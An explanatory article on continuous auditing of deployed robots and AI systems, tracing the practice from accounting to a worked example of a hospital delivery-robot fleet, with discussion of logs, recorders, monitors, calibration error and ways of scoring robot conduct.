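# Continuous auditing of deployed robots and AI systems: methods and limits

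## What is continuous auditing, and why would a robot need it?

Continuous auditing means repeatedly checking a system against requirements fixed in advance while people are using it. Software does most of the checking, and a human auditor investigates whatever it flags. Accountants developed the practice in the late 1980s for large computerised billing systems. Since about 2022, researchers have been trying to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where most formal assessment still happens once, before release. The need is more urgent for robots because they move among people and can injure them, but robots are also much harder to check.

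Suppose a hospital runs 200 robots that deliver meals, linen and medicines. Each robot works 10 hours a day, which gives 60,000 robot-hours in a 30-day month, and the manufacturer installs new software every 30 days. Suppose also that a robot makes harmful contact with a person once every 20,000 robot-hours on average, for example by running over a foot or knocking into someone on crutches. That comes to an average of three harmful contacts a month.

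In mid-January an auditor finds that the fleet meets the hospital's safety requirements. By mid-June the robots have had five software updates and also serve a children's ward and a dementia ward. Many of the porters and nurses who had learned how the robots behave have left. The audit still shows that the January software met the requirements on the wards the robots served then. Some of its findings probably still hold. For example, if nobody has altered the brakes, the measured stopping distance should still be about right, apart from wear. But the fleet has since driven about 300,000 hours, mostly on software the auditor never saw. At the old rate that means about 15 harmful contacts, and the January report can't show whether that rate still applies.

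Three terms help explain how an approval goes out of date. The *operating conditions* (engineers say "operational design domain") are the places, tasks, people and circumstances the approval covers; the children's ward lies outside them. The *certified baseline* is the recorded behaviour, software and operating conditions on which the approval rests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, would have every certificate list the version and safety settings it covers and the changes that call for another review. *Drift* is a gradual change in the system, its inputs or its surroundings that can make earlier test results invalid. For example, wheels wear, and visitors get used to the robots and stop giving way. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) that such drift can lead an AI system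 with a body to collide with things.

### Audit, monitoring, evaluation and certification

People use these four words loosely, and a hospital could easily buy one of them thinking it had bought another.

Staff in the hospital's control room watch the robots on a screen and keep logs of speeds, stops and bumps. This is monitoring, in which the operator watches its own system in use. It supplies evidence, but nobody independent has judged that evidence yet. In an evaluation, an engineer might send a robot down a test corridor 500 times while a dummy steps out in front of it, and count the collisions. The engineer still needs a requirement to tell whether that number is good enough.

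Brackmann, in *Keeping AI in Check*, draws on the international standard for auditing management systems and treats an audit as an independent, documented procedure for judging whether a system meets criteria set beforehand. For the fleet, the auditor would compare the control room's logs, the corridor tests and some interviews with nurses with a written rule such as "no robot exceeds walking pace within two metres of a person", and report a conclusion that the hospital's insurer could rely on. Certification is a recognised body's formal statement that a system meets a standard, usually based on an audit. The January exercise was a *snapshot audit*, which means it described the fleet as it was then. Any certificate based on it would still be on display in June, even if the fleet had changed by then.

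The auditor may work for the audited organisation or for a third party. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) piloted an audit procedure for machine learning on two real cases. In *Pragmatic auditing*, they consider outside audits costly but better at winning trust, particularly when they end in a recognised certificate. Internal audits push developers to write things down. The paper also takes up a suggestion that developers should set out a structured argument for why their system is good enough to use, so that the auditor has specific claims to challenge. In safety engineering, such an argument and its evidence are called a *safety case*. The manufacturer of the delivery robots might argue that they are safe on wards because they detect a person at three metres and can stop within one. An auditor could then ask whether the detection tests included a patient lying on the floor.

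### The accountants' version

In an annual audit of a company's books, the auditor might look at a transaction many months after it happened. This weakness grew worse once the books moved onto computers, where the system might have processed millions more transactions in the meantime. In *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (1989, reprinted 2018), Groomer and Murthy proposed building small audit modules into the application programs. The modules would capture the information an auditor would want as the program ran, and the auditor would read it through a separate interface.

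Two years later Vasarhelyi and Halper, in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991, reprinted 2018), described the Continuous Process Auditing System, or CPAS, which AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for the telephone company's internal auditors. Vasarhelyi (1996) explains in *CPAS/CCM experiences* that CPAS required no changes to the billing system. It collected copies of reports that the billing system already produced for managers, sent them to a separate workstation and extracted the number of bills due to go out, the number held back because of serious data errors and the total dollars billed.

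The auditors' rules then related these figures to one another. Dollars billed, for instance, should equal the value of the invoices received, minus the value of those that failed their checks, plus or minus the change in the value of invoices held over. Auditors used to make such checks once a year, but the software made them every day, with an allowance for the season. It raised an alarm when the two sides of an equation differed by too much. Experience suggested four levels of alarm. The lowest concerned faults in the auditing system, the second went to operating managers, the third called in the auditor for an "exception audit", and the highest warned top management of a crisis.

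This still left auditors with plenty to do. The developers had to get the rules from auditors' working papers and from long interviews. Someone had to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm, and Vasarhelyi conceded that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to do so. A person also had to investigate every exception. Vasarhelyi expected the approach to cost more to set up than a traditional audit, but to provide a deeper examination.

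A later pilot at Siemens comes closer to what a robot auditor would want. *Continuous Auditing* (Chan, Chiu and Vasarhelyi, 2018), a collection that reprints both founding papers, describes it. Siemens ran more than 150 installations of the business software SAP, which its auditors reviewed every 18 to 24 months. The pilot software compared each night's control settings with a recorded baseline and alerted auditors to any difference. Follow-up work estimated that 62 per cent of the controls in the audit plan could arguably become automatic rules. The plan also contained many qualitative questions, such as whether documentation existed for a particular system.

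Experience in accounting offers only limited support for continuous auditing. Almost thirty years after the first paper, Chan and colleagues described adoption in practice as nominal and acknowledged that nobody had yet studied empirically whether continuous auditing improves audit quality. They also record an old objection that an auditor who watches a system every day becomes part of its controls and loses independence. AT&T illustrated this concern when it built a sister system for its managers on the same technology.

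### Carrying the idea over to AI

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, found separate literatures on auditing AI and on continuous auditing, but nothing that combined them. They define the combination as "a (nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that automatically and continuously checks whether an AI system is consistent with the relevant norms and standards. They deliberately leave "principles" out of the definition. Software can't check a principle such as "robots should treat patients with respect" until someone has turned it into a testable norm, such as "a robot waits five seconds before asking a person to move".

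They then scored published tools and frameworks for auditing AI, giving one point for each of six criteria met: it works in real time or nearly so, it repeats regularly, it collects and evaluates data, it runs automatically, it applies predetermined criteria, and it serves a legal requirement. Five or six points meant high suitability for continuous auditing, three or four meant medium, and fewer meant low or uncertain. They report 7 as high, 10 as medium and 18 as low in the text, but 8, 11 and 19 in the full table, which has a few more entries. The three that met all six criteria were guidance from the British data protection authority, guidance from its Singaporean counterpart, and capAI, a University of Oxford procedure for showing conformity with the European Union's AI Act.

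Even those totals make the field look stronger than it is. Minkkinen and colleagues regard only automation, real-time operation and repetition as essential to continuity, since ordinary audits also collect data, apply criteria and serve the law. Of the 38 entries in the table, 25 apply predetermined criteria and 20 are automated, but only 15 work in real time and only 8 repeat regularly. Two frameworks made the high group without any regular repetition, which is odd for a test of continuous auditing. The scores also rest on what the publications describe, not on trials of the tools, and Minkkinen and colleagues warn that their search may have missed some. The high group is a further problem for the hospital because its frameworks deal with such things as bias in automated decisions, data protection and the flow of information through cloud services, and none is designed around a machine that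 moves.

Minkkinen and colleagues also raise the concern that an automated auditor may turn out to be opaque and unpredictable, like the AI systems it checks, and so need auditing itself. They advise keeping the auditing software simple and transparent, and suggest certifying it. That seems achievable for a tool that checks whether a robot is running the approved software, but much less so for one that has to judge from video whether a robot frightened someone.

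Later work has mostly dealt with the records and tools an auditor needs. In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) start with the specific questions an auditor wants to answer, then work out which records are needed. They worked with two industrial projects, one in which software extracts key facts from environmental permits and one in which small companies pool health data for research. From these they drew four requirements: identify the relevant records over the system's whole life, collect them flexibly from components that use different formats, automate the collection, and make the results easy for non-programmers to analyse. They knew of no set of tools that met all four, and their own prototype implements only part of the design. An auditor of the hospital's fleet might ask, "Which software version was robot 114 running when it hit the visitor on Tuesday, and how fast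 was it going?" Nobody can answer that reliably if the hospital stores software versions in one system and speeds in another, and the two systems' clocks don't match.

The 2026 proposals focus on how long an audit's conclusion remains valid. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines language models that a company rents from a provider. It argues that evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model, so the company should record which version answered each request. The hospital is in a similar position because the manufacturer writes the software. Vadlamani and colleagues treat auditing as a statistical problem in which the auditor uses noisy, incomplete data to continually estimate the risk that a system is breaking a stated constraint.

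These writers use "continuous" in different senses. Minkkinen and colleagues mean software that runs almost in real time. Brackmann means a programme in which people repeat a cycle of four phases, from setting the scope to making improvements. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, points out that continuous assurance does not require rerunning every test all the time. This matters for a hospital that can't clear a corridor every night. The sense that suits the fleet is close to the accountants'. Automatic checks run close in time to the events, against criteria fixed in advance, and exceptions go to an auditor. How often people should repeat the slower, human parts is a separate question.

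Little of this has been put into practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems, found that 51.7 per cent of the articles discussed the stage after release, but they mainly covered how to correct a system or roll it back after it had strayed too far.

### How far a robot resembles a ledger

Some of the accountants' methods work almost unchanged for robots. A robot has settings, such as its speed limit, map and list of forbidden areas, and software can compare them with the certified baseline every night, as the Siemens pilot did. The balancing equations also have equivalents. If the fleet should produce 2,000 robot-hours of logs a day and only 1,940 arrive, someone should find out why 60 are missing. Similarly, the number of deliveries accepted should equal the total completed, failed and still under way.

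Auditing a robot's conduct is less like financial auditing. An auditor can check whether an invoice matches the order, but a distance reading alone doesn't show whether a robot moved safely. A robot that passes 40 centimetres from a nurse has probably done nothing wrong, while passing equally close to a patient who is learning to walk again may be dangerous. Someone has to interpret the movement, which is why the robotics researcher Homanga Bharadhwaj has proposed that auditors judge samples of a robot's conduct and report the share that was safe. Automatic checks have very few explicit criteria to apply because, as Vadlamani and colleagues observe, much safety research still assumes that people know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

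Complete records would not settle every dispute either. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than others. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across racial groups. Both claims hold up on the same data because each side used a different definition of fairness. A hospital that requires that "robots must not obstruct staff" without defining obstruction should expect the same kind of argument.

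Robot errors also need to be caught sooner than billing errors, because a company can correct a wrong bill and apologise the day after CPAS finds it, but no one can undo a broken hip. Overnight checks on the fleet can prevent later injuries. To prevent one that is about to happen, the robot still has to rely on its sensors and brakes.

The hardest difference is that a robot's log contains only what its sensors picked up, whereas an accounting entry is itself what the auditor checks. A robot might round a corner at a permitted speed, and an elderly visitor might step back to avoid it, trip and fall against a door frame. Because the robot touched nobody, its bumper would register no contact, the log would show an ordinary turn, and every automatic check would pass. Accountants face a similar problem when a clerk never enters an invoice, but the missing money tends to show up eventually as a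 total that doesn't balance. The fleet's data has no total that the visitor's fall would change. To find such cases, an auditor has to read the hospital's accident book or ask people on the ward.

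## What would an auditor of working robots examine?

An auditor of the hospital's fleet would examine six things: how the robots behave, the software and settings they run, their hardware and sensors, the building, the people who work around them, and the manufacturer's procedures. Computers record the first two in great detail but record very little about the building and the people, so an auditor who works mostly from logs will learn much more about the software than about the building or the people. Specialists raised the same worry about AI in general at workshops for Rao, Keller and colleagues' *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They called it the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are plentiful.

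### The evidence for each

To assess the robots' conduct, the auditor has logs of positions, speeds, stops and bumper contacts, and perhaps video. A log can show that robot 114 went through a doorway at 0.8 metres a second. But it records only what the robot detected, so the auditor can't use it to work out how often the software overlooks a child. Rao and colleagues describe this shortage of "ground truth", or reliable facts for checking a system's output, as a notable barrier to monitoring. Before anyone could score the fleet's conduct, someone would have to mark every person in a sample of the video or stage tests with dummies.

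Software and settings are the easiest to check because they are compared with the certified baseline every night. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the governance of such AI with that of ordinary AI. Software auditability is one of only two elements they carry over unchanged. A match with the baseline confirms that a robot runs the approved software, but doesn't show how the robot will behave the first time it encounters a patient on crutches.

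Hardware data include error codes, battery voltages, motor currents and maintenance records, but these have gaps too. A self-test may confirm that a camera is sending images without detecting yoghurt on its lens. Some facts need a physical measurement. Yang and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI alleged that its humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. An auditor could test that claim with a force gauge, but not from the logs of robots that have never hit anyone. Because 200 robots wear at different rates, the auditor has to measure a sample of them.

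An auditor can learn about the building from the hospital's floor plans, the robots' maps, and records from lifts and automatic doors. A map probably doesn't show that linen cages block half the corridor every Thursday, which matters if the approval assumed that a robot and a wheelchair could pass each other.

To learn how people work with the robots, an auditor can examine training records, rosters, and a log of every time someone pressed an emergency stop or took control of a robot remotely. These records are easy to misread. A month without emergency stops may mean that nothing went wrong, or that the new nurses don't know where the button is. Rao and colleagues found that human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published literature, which they regard as a possible sign of neglect. Surveying people is also difficult because, as one participant pointed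 out, most users ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

The manufacturer's procedures produce test reports, change records, complaint files and sometimes a safety case. These documents show that a procedure exists. An auditor could check whether anyone follows it by tracing one complaint from a ward to an engineer's decision. Often the documents are missing. One of the two pilots by Benbouzid and colleagues examined the vision module of GARMI, a care robot for older people. The project had carried out a substantial ethical analysis, but its management of data and models had left too few records to make the whole system auditable. The module also collected patients' facial expressions, gestures and body positions, and the project had yet to demonstrate explicitly that this complied with data protection law.

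### Is the list complete?

Rao and colleagues ran three workshops with more than 250 participants in total, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted their findings into six categories of monitoring. The table applies each category to the delivery robots.

| NIST category | What it asks | An example from the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do the robots still stop in time for a person? |
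| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Do the lifts, wireless network and chargers work, and do all the logs arrive? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality for people? | Can a patient tell which way a robot is about to turn? |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Could a visitor's phone send a robot a command? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Do the robots stay on the approved wards? |
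| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do long-stay patients talk to fewer people now that a robot brings lunch? |

The comparison shows that an audit should also consider people who want to misuse a robot and effects, such as loneliness, that no single robot causes. An auditor could inspect all six objects listed at the start of this section without considering either.

NIST's list leaves out some of what an auditor would need to examine in a robot. Rao and colleagues limit their scope to an AI system and the components it directly interacts with, and they say that their findings are particularly relevant to generative AI. An auditor would have to put a worn brake under functionality, and no category fits a wet floor well. Yang and colleagues list several elements of governance that have no counterpart in digital AI, including physical safety, hardware auditability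 and disclosure of the hardware's condition. Vadlamani and colleagues turn the NIST categories into six types of audit and rename one of them "safety and security", but most of what they put under it concerns attacks, misuse and deception. Robots can also injure people without an attacker, for example by running over someone's foot when their wheels slip.

### What a recorder has to store

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a professor of human-centred computing at Oxford, argued that robots should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. According to MIRMI's *The Responsible Robotics & AI consortium project will come to an end*, an account of robotics research in Munich, the box should record all the data generated when people and the robot interact. The Munich project has a recorder of this kind, though its developers prefer a more neutral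 name.

Suppose robot 114 runs over a visitor's foot outside a lift at 14:32. An investigator will want to know what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, what the software decided to do, and what the wheels then did. Leaving out any of these can hide the cause. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its perception software misclassified the situation and its planning software then began to pull over instead of staying still. A recording of only camera images and wheel speeds would have shown the pedestrian and the movement, but not the misclassification that led the taxi to move.

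Commands and movements also need separate entries. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (2026), a paper on software that assigns factory jobs, proposes recording the software's decisions separately from what actually happened. It also proposes freezing the information used for each decision, so that later updates can't obscure it. If robot 114 received a stop command two seconds before it reached the foot, the investigator should look at the brakes and the floor. If no command came, the fault more likely lies in the software or the sensors. With only one of the two entries, the hospital and the manufacturer could keep blaming each other.

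The recorder should also keep the software version, the settings in force, and every human intervention, noting whether it came from the ward or the control room. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents that control robots, also records whether the supervising software allowed the robot to use a given skill, the result of each rule check, which alarms went off, and what the robot did to recover. For the hospital, these records would include each time the software refused a robot's request to enter a forbidden area.

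All these entries need a common clock. A clock error of half a second could make it appear that a nurse pressed the stop button after the contact instead of before. In that time, a robot moving at one metre a second travels half a metre. Rao and colleagues cite work on distributed systems in which communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every part at the same instant. The robots, lifts and control room should therefore synchronise their clocks regularly and record how much the clocks differed.

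Writing such records need not slow a robot down. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) presents TRACE, a control design that stores the evidence behind each decision as the robot makes it. In a test of 500 decision cycles across five scenarios, 98.1 per cent of the decisions could be reconstructed afterwards, and TRACE added about 0.12 milliseconds to each cycle. The test took place entirely in simulation, with artificial sensor noise and faults. An auditor would want to know which decisions could not be reconstructed, since a robot is most likely to lose data when something is going wrong.

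Storage is a bigger obstacle, mainly because of video. The estimates below assume a modest text log, one laser scanner that measures distances, and four cameras recording compressed video.

| Record | Assumed rate per robot | Fleet total in 30 days (60,000 robot-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, commands, decisions, versions, interventions | 8 kilobytes a second | 1.7 terabytes |
| Laser scans | 40 kilobytes a second | 8.6 terabytes |
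| Video from four cameras | 2 megabytes a second | 432 terabytes |

The first two rows come to about 10 terabytes a month, which a hospital could reasonably keep for years. Video makes up about 98 per cent of the total. The hospital could reduce it by keeping only the minute around each event, such as a hard stop or a bumper contact. With one event per robot-hour, that cuts the video to about 7 terabytes a month. But a fall like that of the elderly visitor, whom the robot never touched, would not trigger an event, and the recorder would delete the only pictures of it. The hospital could instead keep all video for three days, which takes about 43 terabytes at any time, and save the relevant part when a ward reports an accident. That requires someone to report the accident within three days, and it also requires filming many patients.

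### Robots in the ventilation ducts

Records of real operation are especially important because much of a robot maker's evidence may come from simulation. Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) encountered this problem with robots that clean hospital ventilation systems in the European Union. *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* presents the framework they developed for auditing robots whose control software uses reinforcement learning, meaning that it learns by trial and error from rewards. They tried the framework on this deployment.

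They began with duties in the EU's AI Act, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release, and turned them into concrete audit criteria and working practices for each stage of the system's life. The difficulty is easy to see with human oversight. Nobody can stand beside a robot inside a duct, so a duty to oversee it gives an auditor little to check. A usable criterion would specify who watches the robot, what they can see, and how quickly they can stop it. Lucaj and colleagues also had to deal with learned behaviour that is hard to explain, responsibility spread over several organisations, and overlap between the AI Act, the EU's Machinery Regulation and rules specific to the field. They had no harmonised standards to follow. (The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.)

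Lucaj and colleagues found that auditing helped with compliance and improved the system when it started early. They also concluded that existing audit methods, developed mainly for software and for models that learn from labelled examples, are insufficient for robots, because compliance evidence from simulation does not guarantee safety in the real world. This is a serious problem for approaches that rely on existing checks, such as *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025), which maps the Act's duties to technical and organisational mechanisms already available and demonstrates this on a system from the car industry. The mapping is useful as long as those mechanisms measure the right thing.

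Developers have good reasons to use simulation. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) gives the example of software for cooling a data centre, where a realistic test needs a large building full of expensive servers and a mistake could start a fire. It also notes that most reinforcement learning research takes place in simulation and that researchers rarely report real-world results. But if a simulator gets the friction of greasy dust wrong, a robot could complete 10,000 simulated cleaning runs without a failure and still get stuck in its first real duct. More runs would not help, because each would contain the same error.

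A *digital twin*, a virtual copy that engineers keep matched to the real system, reduces this problem. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) recommends one for AI that controls heating and ventilation, partly because it lets people replay a decision against the building's actual behaviour. According to the paper, the twin narrows the gap between simulation and reality but doesn't close it. An auditor can use a twin to decide which situations to test, but still has to test some of them in a real duct. The ventilation robots show that an auditor should ask whether each test result in a safety case came from a simulator or a machine, though a single case can't show how often simulated evidence misleads.

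### A separate monitor, and why averaging doesn't help

Real measurements can also share a mistake. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) specifies an Independent Conformance Monitor, a component that produces evidence of how a robot behaved. The author is concerned that mobile robots, including humanoids, are entering factories faster than anyone writes standards for them. Each of the specification's eleven requirements follows from a legal duty or a physical constraint and comes with a test that an outside party can carry out. The paper also derives three limits on what such a monitor can do.

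The monitor responds too slowly to be part of any loop that has to react to danger, so it can record that a robot moved too fast but can't stop it.

An auditor would also examine accuracy. Calibration sets the smallest deviation that a check can detect, and averaging more readings can't improve on it. Suppose a sensor measures a robot's speed, and each reading equals the true speed plus a fixed calibration error *b* and random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and is independent from one reading to the next, the average of *n* readings equals the true speed plus *b*, give or take about σ/√*n*, so taking more readings reduces the noise but leaves *b* unchanged.

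Suppose the speed limit is 1.00 metre per second, the robot travels at 1.04, the sensor reads 0.05 too low, and the noise in each reading is 0.10. After 10,000 readings, the noise in the average has shrunk to 0.001, and the monitor reports 0.99. The robot passes, although it is breaking the limit. A million readings would reduce the noise further, but the average would still be 0.05 too low. To discover the error, someone has to compare the sensor with a better instrument, for example by timing the robot between two light beams a known distance apart. Averaging over all 200 robots would help only if their calibration errors differed and tended to cancel out, which is unlikely if one factory calibrated every sensor on the same faulty equipment.

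The remaining limit affects checks that compare a robot with a reference the monitor records when it starts. Recording that reference before the machine has settled can disable the check without any warning, and the log will look as though the robot complied. For example, a motor may draw a high current for the first few seconds. A monitor that records this as normal might never detect a jammed wheel that later pushes the current up. An auditor can test for this by creating a small, known fault and seeing whether the monitor reports it.

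The specification includes no empirical validation. The point about averaging hardly needs any, because it follows from arithmetic. But nobody has yet shown that a monitor meeting all eleven requirements would catch real violations in a working fleet, or how many false alarms it would raise.

### Checking whether the job was done

In *RobAuditor*, Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues (2025) address a different task, which is determining whether a robot's action succeeded. They demonstrate their method on robots that test medical products for sterility and work with flexible tubes, thin needles and transparent containers. Even telling whether a gripper is holding a needle is difficult, and the best check for a needle may not suit a bottle.

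The robot sends RobAuditor a record of its actions and sensor readings. RobAuditor replays them in a digital twin and stores the result as a structured history that links each action to what the robot sensed at the time. During the job or afterwards, the control program or a person can query RobAuditor about whether an action succeeded or whether a planned one is feasible. RobAuditor selects small checking programs that suit the action, the objects and the available sensors, and combines their results. In one grasping example, touch has a weight of 0.40 and measured movement 0.38. The reply contains a yes or no, a degree of confidence, an explanation and, after a failure, possibly a recovery plan. The twin can add information that the action record lacks. For instance, the record might show that the robot inserted a needle into a bottle cap, while the simulated forces indicate that the needle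 broke.

This gives an auditor much more detail than a speed measurement, but it is less independent. RobAuditor depends on the robot to report its actions, because Kenghagho and colleagues had not yet integrated the part that would infer them from movement and sensor data alone. The Independent Conformance Monitor would keep its evidence separate from the robot's reports, but it would be poorly suited to checking whether lunch reached the right bed. A hospital could use both and still miss a fall like the elderly visitor's.

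### What has to be inspected on site

To find such cases, the auditor has to visit the wards, including at night and on the busy Thursday when the linen arrives. The logs omit some physical problems, such as wet floors, loose cables, dirty lenses, or an emergency button hidden behind a stack of trays. The auditor can check for these directly and, without warning, ask a few nurses to stop a robot.

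Workarounds are harder to find because people may not think of them as problems. A porter might have taped over a sensor that kept stopping the robot, or nurses might have learned to nudge it aside with a foot. Patients may adapt too. If someone recovering from a hip operation stops walking in the corridor because the robots make her nervous, the logs will show only that the corridor was unusually clear. The accident book may help with falls, but the auditor has to talk to the patient or the physiotherapist to learn that she is staying in bed.

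A visit can also help the auditor roughly estimate how much the logs miss. The auditor could stand in a corridor for several hours, write down each time someone steps aside for a robot or stumbles near one, and then look up the same moments in the fleet's data. If the auditor saw 20 such moments and only six appear in the logs as unusual, the auditor should put little trust in a low count in the monthly report. People behave differently near someone with a clipboard, so the auditor should stay long enough for them to stop noticing.

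## How is a robot's conduct turned into a score?

An auditor with logs, video and notes from the wards still needs a result that the hospital can compare from month to month. A simple one is the share of the robot's conduct that people judged acceptable. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) sketches a way to do this for robots that learn their behaviour from data.

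### Marking a run segment by segment

The procedure needs a list of tasks and a group of human auditors. The robot carries out a task, and the auditors divide its run into time segments. Each auditor gives a segment a tick if the robot was both safe and compliant (acting in line with people's preferences), and a cross if it failed on either count. To adapt one of Bharadhwaj's examples, a robot that moves a cup of water to the right place would still get a cross if it spilled some on a laptop along the way.

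The auditors then combine their marks for each segment. Bharadhwaj leaves the method open, but a majority vote would work. The share of segments with a tick is the robot's score for that task. The auditors repeat this for every task and list the scores in a *specification sheet*, which comes with the robot so that the user can see which tasks to give it. In the paper's illustration, three tasks score 0.87 ± 0.11, 0.52 ± 0.08 and 0.67 ± 0.12. The number after the ± is the standard deviation between auditors. It doesn't measure how much the score might change if the same auditors watched a different set of runs.

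Despite his paper's title, Bharadhwaj designed the procedure for use before release. The auditors also take part in training, where they respond to a cross by replacing the robot's goal with another from a prepared set. He wrote that the scheme would not be practical as it stood, because people can't watch a robot train for hours or days, changing the goal may disrupt its learning, and someone has to write a reasonable set of alternative goals.

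A hospital that used only the scoring, on robots already at work, would avoid the problems with goals but have far more to watch. The fleet produces 7.2 million half-minute segments a month. Watching one in every 1,000 would take an auditor a manageable 60 hours, but a random sample of that size has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of including any of the month's three harmful contacts. The auditors would therefore also have to examine every segment with a bumper contact, a hard stop or a complaint. They should report these segments separately, because adding them to the random sample would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

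Conditions vary more in service than in testing before release, when auditors can repeat a task under controlled variations. A robot's score on a hospital ward may fall in December because the robot has changed or simply because visitors fill the corridors. Sending a few robots along the same test route every month would help to separate these explanations. Each recorded score would also need a date, a software version and a list of wards.

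### A collision can score better than a hesitation

Suppose a delivery takes 10 minutes and the auditors divide it into 20 segments of 30 seconds, marking each as compliant or non-compliant. In one run, the robot hits a visitor's ankle but otherwise behaves well, so 19 of the 20 segments are compliant and it scores 0.95. In another run, it hesitates at empty doorways in three segments. This harms nobody, but the auditors mark all three as non-compliant, so the robot scores 17/20, or 0.85. The run in which the robot hurt someone gets the higher score because every non-compliant segment counts the same, regardless of how serious the harm was.

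The score also depends on the length of the segments. With five-minute segments, the delivery has only two, the collision spoils one, and the same run scores 0.5. If a run of length *T* has segments of length *L*, one momentary fault lowers the score by *L*/*T*, so with one-second segments the robot would score 0.998. As segments get shorter, the score approaches the share of time during which nothing was wrong. A collision takes almost no time and so barely changes that share, which is why shorter segments don't make the score more accurate. With long segments, several faults can count as one. Three hesitations within the same five-minute segment would give a score of 0.5, like the collision, while three spread over both segments would give 0.

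Bharadhwaj suggests "sufficiently long" segments for training, but only so that the robot's goal doesn't change too often. An auditor can avoid the problem by counting faults per delivery or per hour. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a test of robots that act on images and spoken or written instructions, instead tracks each safety rule throughout a run and shows when the robot breaks it. In one successful run, the contact force spiked and fell again within a single step of the robot's control program.

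### Weights, separate scores and limits

Several remedies deal with severity. The table applies them to the two deliveries.

| Method | Run with one collision | Run with three hesitations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 30-second segments | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Same, but a collision counts as 20 crosses | 0 | 0.85 |
| Separate scores | Safety 0.95, smoothness 1.00 | Safety 1.00, smoothness 0.85 |
| Limit of no collisions | Fail | Pass |

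Severity weights put the two runs in the right order, but someone has to choose the number 20, which implies that 20 hesitations are as bad as an injured ankle. Averaging can also hide the collision again, since one delivery that scores 0 among 999 faultless ones still leaves an average of 0.999. *R-BED* rejects composite scores. It calculates an expected loss only where severity has a real unit, such as money or hours of outage, and it never turns ordered levels like "minor" and "severe" into numbers to average them. Weights are still useful for deciding which faults to investigate first, because a badly chosen weight there wastes some time but doesn't hide an injury.

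Scoring each aspect of a robot's conduct separately keeps good performance in one from hiding bad performance in another. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot control models on 97 simulated tasks, each of which had a safe and an unsafe way to reach the goal. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. If it simply takes the can, the bottle falls, but a check of the can's final position still records a success. With ordinary instructions, the models reached the goal in 33.7 per cent of attempts but did so safely in only 9.8 per cent, so about 71 per cent of the successes were unsafe. Human judges in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) similarly rated many of one model's successful runs as low quality.

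A safety score can also mislead on its own. In SafeStage, the model that least often left objects in a dangerous position also completed the fewest tasks, and Luo and colleagues suggest that it rarely got far enough in a task to leave an object anywhere. Similarly, a delivery robot that stopped whenever it saw a person would have an excellent safety score but make very few deliveries.

Separate scores need fixed limits, or a manager who wants to keep the robots could argue that excellent navigation makes up for poor detection of people. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft scheme from the company Wybe Labs for certifying healthcare robots, sets a required level *R* for each critical ability. A robot passes only if the level it demonstrates, *C*, is at least *R* for every critical ability. In the scheme's example, a robot that moves patients from bed to wheelchair would fail if its fall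 detection was below the required level, however well it navigated. The levels in this example run from 1 to 4 and indicate only an order, so Eide and Holt don't add or average the margins. They do allow subtraction for physical measurements, so a robot that never exceeds 40 newtons of unexpected force has 10 newtons to spare under a limit of 50.

The same problem arises with self-driving cars. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine cars that halve the number of deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. The public might well reject these cars despite the lower total. Koopman and Widen want self-driving cars to meet several criteria at once, including not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. For the hospital, this would mean checking that a fall in total contacts didn't come with a rise on the dementia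 ward.

Limits have to suit the size of the fleet, and for rare events they have to be rates. If a fleet of 200 robots averages three harmful contacts a month, and the contacts occur independently, it would fail a limit of zero in about 19 months out of 20. The hospital could reasonably aim for zero, but a test that the fleet almost always fails would not show whether harmful contacts were becoming more frequent.

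### Limits tied to a safety case

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, connects limits to the safety case through *safety performance indicators*. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Suppose the manufacturer claims that its robots reliably stop within one metre. The indicator could be the share of stops that take more than one metre, with a threshold of one in 10,000. If the share exceeds the threshold, the claim is false and the manufacturer has to revise its argument, the robot or both.

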